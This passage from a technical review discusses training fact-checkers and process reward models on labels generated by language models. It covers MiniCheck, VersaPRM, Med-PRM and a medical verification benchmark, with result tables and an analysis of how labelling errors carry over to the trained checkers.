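The generated corpus ties on MultiNLI, from which the generator learned to write and label pairs, and loses by 18 and 27 points on the other two. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that each NLI dataset has its own style, which a large set of similar examples captures best. Their method varies the text but keeps one definition of the labels, so it can reduce covariate shift but not concept shift. Adding the generated pairs to a test's own training corpus usually helped the larger models a little. T5-small fell from 48.3% to 37.9% on ANLI when trained on both, perhaps because it is too small to learn from such a mixture.

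T5-XXL scored 88.1 on TRUE after training on TrueTeacher, a narrower corpus from 2023, against 85.8 after training on the generated corpus. TrueTeacher consists of news summaries written by models and labelled by an NLI model based on FLAN-PaLM 540B. Five of TRUE's eleven sets are summaries, so TrueTeacher resembles the test more closely. For reasoning steps, this favours collecting steps that models have written over inventing pairs in many genres.

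### Deleting the sentence a claim depends on

*MiniCheck* (2024) describes a small checker whose training labels come largely from how GPT-4 assembled the examples. A language model first splits a human-written claim into single facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. If the fact is that a drug halved relapses, the sentences might be "In two equal groups, 40 patients on placebo relapsed" and "Twenty patients on the drug relapsed" (an invented example). GPT-4 then writes a document that includes all the sentences, and the document supports the claim.

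To make an unsupported example, GPT-4 rewrites the document without one of the two sentences and checks that the remaining sentence and the other facts don't support the fact on their own. The new document is on the right subject but lacks one piece of the evidence needed to support the fact. This method produces large numbers of the hard examples that Qiu and colleagues found so useful.

A second method starts from documents that people wrote. GPT-4 summarises each third of a document. The researchers then delete one sentence at a time from the text, and GPT-4 labels whether each fact in the summary still follows. The two methods gave about 14,000 examples, and the researchers added 21,000 ANLI pairs that earlier models had misclassified.

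They tested the checkers on LLM-AggreFact, which combines ten datasets of claims, mostly written by models, with labels from people. The scores are balanced accuracy in percent, with one threshold for all ten sets:

| Checker | Parameters | Average of ten sets | REVEAL | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on 1.7 million NLI and fact-checking pairs | 11 billion | 61.0 | 87.2 | 55.6 |
| Flan-T5 trained on all of ANLI | 770 million | 61.4 | 77.5 | 52.2 |
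| AlignScore, an earlier specialised checker | 355 million | 70.4 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| MiniCheck, based on Flan-T5 | 770 million | 74.7 | 86.2 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4, prompted | not published | 75.3 | 87.8 | 59.2 |

The second and fourth rows use the same base model, so the 13-point gap comes from the training data. MiniCheck also used about a fifth as many training examples. Checking the whole test set cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. Splitting each claim into facts before checking, as several systems do, lowered MiniCheck's score by 1.4 points and would have multiplied its cost by two to four.

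The gain varies widely between datasets. On REVEAL's reasoning steps, checked against Wikipedia, MiniCheck is no better than the older T5. On ExpertQA, every checker performs close to chance, and fine-tuning on expert labels helped more. The rates estimated earlier imply that it raised a T5 classifier's balanced accuracy by about 12 points, while MiniCheck leads the T5 in the table by 3.4 points. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different test claims.

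"GPT-4-level" performance is less impressive now than it was in 2024. The version used in Vinod and Erk's fact-checking system is about nine times the size of the best model in the original paper.

### Mathematics verifiers on other subjects

A process reward model (PRM) takes a question and a solution and estimates the probability that each step is correct. Unlike an entailment classifier, it has no fixed premise and may draw on any knowledge stored in its base model. Most PRMs are trained on mathematics, and *PRO-Step* (2026) notes that research on them still concentrates on formal reasoning, where logic can verify each step.

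Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, tested mathematics PRMs on multiple-choice questions from 14 college subjects, with up to 150 questions in each. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 16 solutions to each question. The baseline is a plain vote, which takes the most common answer. In the weighted vote, each solution counts in proportion to the score of its weakest step. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. Its last column is for VersaPRM, a PRM that Zeng and colleagues trained further on steps from all 14 subjects:

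| Subject | Plain vote | Weighted by a mathematics PRM | Weighted by VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4 | 67.2 | 68.9 |
| Physics | 58.5 | 61.5 | 64.9 |
| Chemistry | 58.7 | 60.7 | 66.1 |
| Biology | 75.4 | 75.7 | 80.0 |
| Health | 63.4 | 63.5 | 65.5 |
| Law | 35.9 | 36.3 | 43.9 |
| History | 49.2 | 49.4 | 50.7 |
| All 14 subjects | 57.2 | 58.2 | 61.2 |

The mathematics PRM, a version of Qwen 2.5, helped with mathematics, physics and chemistry and made almost no difference to health, law or history. (The paper's abstract credits it with a gain of 1.3 points in law, but the detailed results give that gain to another PRM, Math-Shepherd.)

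A second study gives a more mixed picture. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, used another mathematics PRM from the Qwen 2.5 family and treated every dataset except MATH, a set of competition problems, as outside its domain. One of these was ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote the solutions:

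| Method | Accuracy on MATH (%) | Accuracy on ScienceQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One solution | 70.6 | 56.0 |
| Plain vote of 25 solutions | 76.5 | 63.4 |
| Vote of 25, weighted by the PRM | 80.5 | 67.0 |
| Search that keeps the steps the PRM scores highest | 77.4 | 44.8 |
| The study's own method | 81.1 | 70.3 |

Weighting the vote added 4.0 points on MATH and 3.6 on ScienceQA, so this PRM was nearly as useful outside its domain as inside it. The two studies used different PRMs, different models to write the solutions, and questions of different difficulty. Any of these differences could explain why one study found a benefit in science and the other found little outside mathematics and closely related subjects.

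Using the same PRM to guide a search made results much worse. The search writes several versions of each next step and continues from those with the highest scores. On ScienceQA, this was 11 points worse than taking a single solution. If the scores are noisy, the highest one often belongs to a step that the PRM has overrated, and a wider search finds more such steps. Fadeeva and colleagues found that results on ScienceQA got worse once this search kept three or more solutions in progress. Part of the problem may also be that a step can be correct without making progress, for instance by restating the question.

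Their own method uses the scores less strictly, accepting a proposed step with a probability that depends on the PRM's score and on a second model's estimate of how likely the solution is to end correctly. It then takes a vote among five solutions.

### What model-labelled steps add

To train VersaPRM, Zeng and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write solutions to 5,750 questions and the larger Llama 3.1 70B find the first bad step in each solution. They labelled the steps before it as correct and discarded those after it. The 70B model's prompt included the right answer and a definition of a bad step. This produced 84,098 solutions with about 487,000 labelled steps.

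VersaPRM beat the plain vote by 4.1 points overall and by 7.9 in law. The law gain amounts to only 11 or 12 of 145 questions, and the 1.5-point gain in history to about two questions. These scores measure how often the vote reaches the right answer, not how well VersaPRM recognises a faulty step.

The variety of subjects seems to matter. A PRM trained on a random mixture of subjects did better than one trained on the same amount of mathematics, and slightly better even on mathematics. RoBERTa gained nothing from a mixture of fields on MSciNLI, but those fields were five neighbouring areas of computer science. Adding about 74,000 deliberately faulty steps written by a language model brought no significant improvement.

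Checking a step of medical reasoning requires facts that a labelling model may not know. *Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) therefore gave its labeller retrieved documents, such as clinical guidelines and textbooks, along with the question and the right answer. The resulting training set cost less than $20. The trained model also receives retrieved documents when it scores steps. A common cheaper method has a model complete the solution many times from each step, and labels the step as good if any completion reaches the right answer. With that method, a sound early step in a hard case can count as bad because every completion fails.

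On seven medical test sets, Med-PRM with a weighted vote averaged 73.5%. MedS3, an earlier medical PRM that used the completion method, averaged 71.1%, and Llama 3.1 8B without a verifier averaged 64.8%. Med-PRM's 8.7-point gain over Llama comes partly from sampling up to 64 solutions per question and from further training of the model that wrote them, not only from the labels. On open-ended cases based on the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MedS3 scored higher, 55.0% to 52.5%.

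Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedPRMBench*, tested whether such verifiers can pick out the faulty steps themselves. Language models inserted 14 kinds of error into medical arguments, such as an invented finding or a missing safety check, and 86 physicians reviewed the results. The test has 6,500 questions. In the table, the figures marked "about" are estimates from the published scores, which imply that roughly 37% of the steps in the altered arguments were faulty:

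| Verifier | Faulty steps caught (%) | Sound steps accepted (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best mathematics PRM | 32 | about 95 | about 63 |
| Med-PRM | 84 | about 40 | about 62 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 79 | about 74 | about 77 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on the benchmark's own training set | 76 | 95 | 85 |

Med-PRM caught far more errors than the mathematics PRM, but it also rejected most sound steps. By balanced accuracy, its medical training gave it no advantage. The test may be unfair to Med-PRM, because Zheng and colleagues' task supplies only a question and an argument, without the guidelines that Med-PRM was trained to use. Still, a verifier that helps choose between whole answers can be poor at checking single steps.

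The last row shows how much training on the same kind of error helps. Even this model caught only 53% of the steps that skipped a prerequisite and 69% of those that omitted a safety check. Medical training also raised its score on ProcessBench, a mathematics test, from 11 to 55. A Llama model with the same medical training did slightly better on the medical test but scored 25 on ProcessBench, so the transfer depends heavily on what the base model had already learned.

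### Do the labeller's mistakes pass to the checker?

The main objection to all this data is that a checker trained on a language model's labels will learn its mistakes and its idea of what "entails" means. Whether it does depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose a labeller flips one label in five at random. If a step has probability *p* of being sound, a checker that learns perfectly from these labels will give it the score

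0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

The score rises with *p*, so the checker still ranks steps in the right order, and any step more likely sound than not scores above 0.5. But no score can exceed 0.8, so a threshold of 0.9 would reject every step. Random mistakes therefore harm calibration more than ranking, and temperature scaling or a new threshold can correct most of the harm.

If the labeller rejects every sound step that relies on an unstated drug interaction, the checker will learn to reject them too. More training data labelled the same way would only reinforce that error.

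Some checkers are more accurate than the labels they were trained on, as one would expect if many of the labelling mistakes are random. On the 490 pairs that people labelled, the T5-large trained on the generated corpus agreed with the majority 83.7% of the time, compared with 80.4% for the generator's labels. MiniCheck beat GPT-4 on four of the ten sets in its benchmark. The RoBERTa that Weir and colleagues trained on GPT-4's judgements was also more precise than GPT-4.

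MiniCheck's method also gives GPT-4 an easier task than the checker it trains. GPT-4 compares one fact with a few sentences, while MiniCheck must reach the same verdict from a whole document. Similarly, VersaPRM's labeller is given the right answer, and Med-PRM's is given the guidelines as well.

The labeller may need the right answer and the definitions in its prompt. Zeng and colleagues checked labels by hand for 30 questions and agreed with 83% of the labeller's "correct" labels and 70% of its "faulty" ones. When they removed both the answer and the definitions, the first figure fell to 7%, which means that the labeller now found faults in nearly all the sound solutions. Because they removed both at once, it isn't clear which mattered more. If it was the answer, the method will work for examination questions but not for contract disputes or live patients, where nobody has the right answer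 in advance.

A checker also learns its labeller's definition of a bad step. VersaPRM's labeller had to mark a step as bad if it was hard to verify or contradicted the right answer. A conclusion that follows validly from an earlier false premise can contradict the right answer, so a checker trained on these labels learns to test something closer to agreement with the right answer than to entailment by the previous steps. The direct judges in UroReason accepted most of the faulty clinical steps, so a checker trained on labels from similar judges would probably learn to accept most of them too.

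GPT-4 and MiniCheck, which was trained on examples GPT-4 generated, did almost equally badly on ExpertQA. This is the clearest sign that they share a weakness, but it doesn't prove that MiniCheck got it from GPT-4. AlignScore, which wasn't trained on those examples, was less than a point behind, and the experts' labels may simply be hard to predict from the documents.

Tests that rely on language models can hide mistakes inherited from those models. In *Explainable Semantic Text Relations*, Aperstein, Gottlib and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark by having GPT-4.1 rewrite passages. They kept only the examples in which a language model could reliably answer the questions the text was meant to settle, then tested GPT-4.1 on them. A filter like this removes many of the cases where the model's judgement is wrong.

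Zheng and colleagues made the most direct comparison between model-made and expert-reviewed data by training their PRM with and without the physicians' review. Without the review, it caught 70% of the faulty steps instead of 77%, and it raised a false alarm on 5.6% of fully correct arguments instead of 2.1%. The gain from review is worth having in medicine, but most of the performance came from the model-made data.

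But the comparison probably understates what the physicians could add. Zheng and colleagues accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models agreed with it. They discarded 1,600 of the 14,982 candidate questions because the models did not agree, and did not test whether training on the physicians' version of those cases would have produced a better checker.
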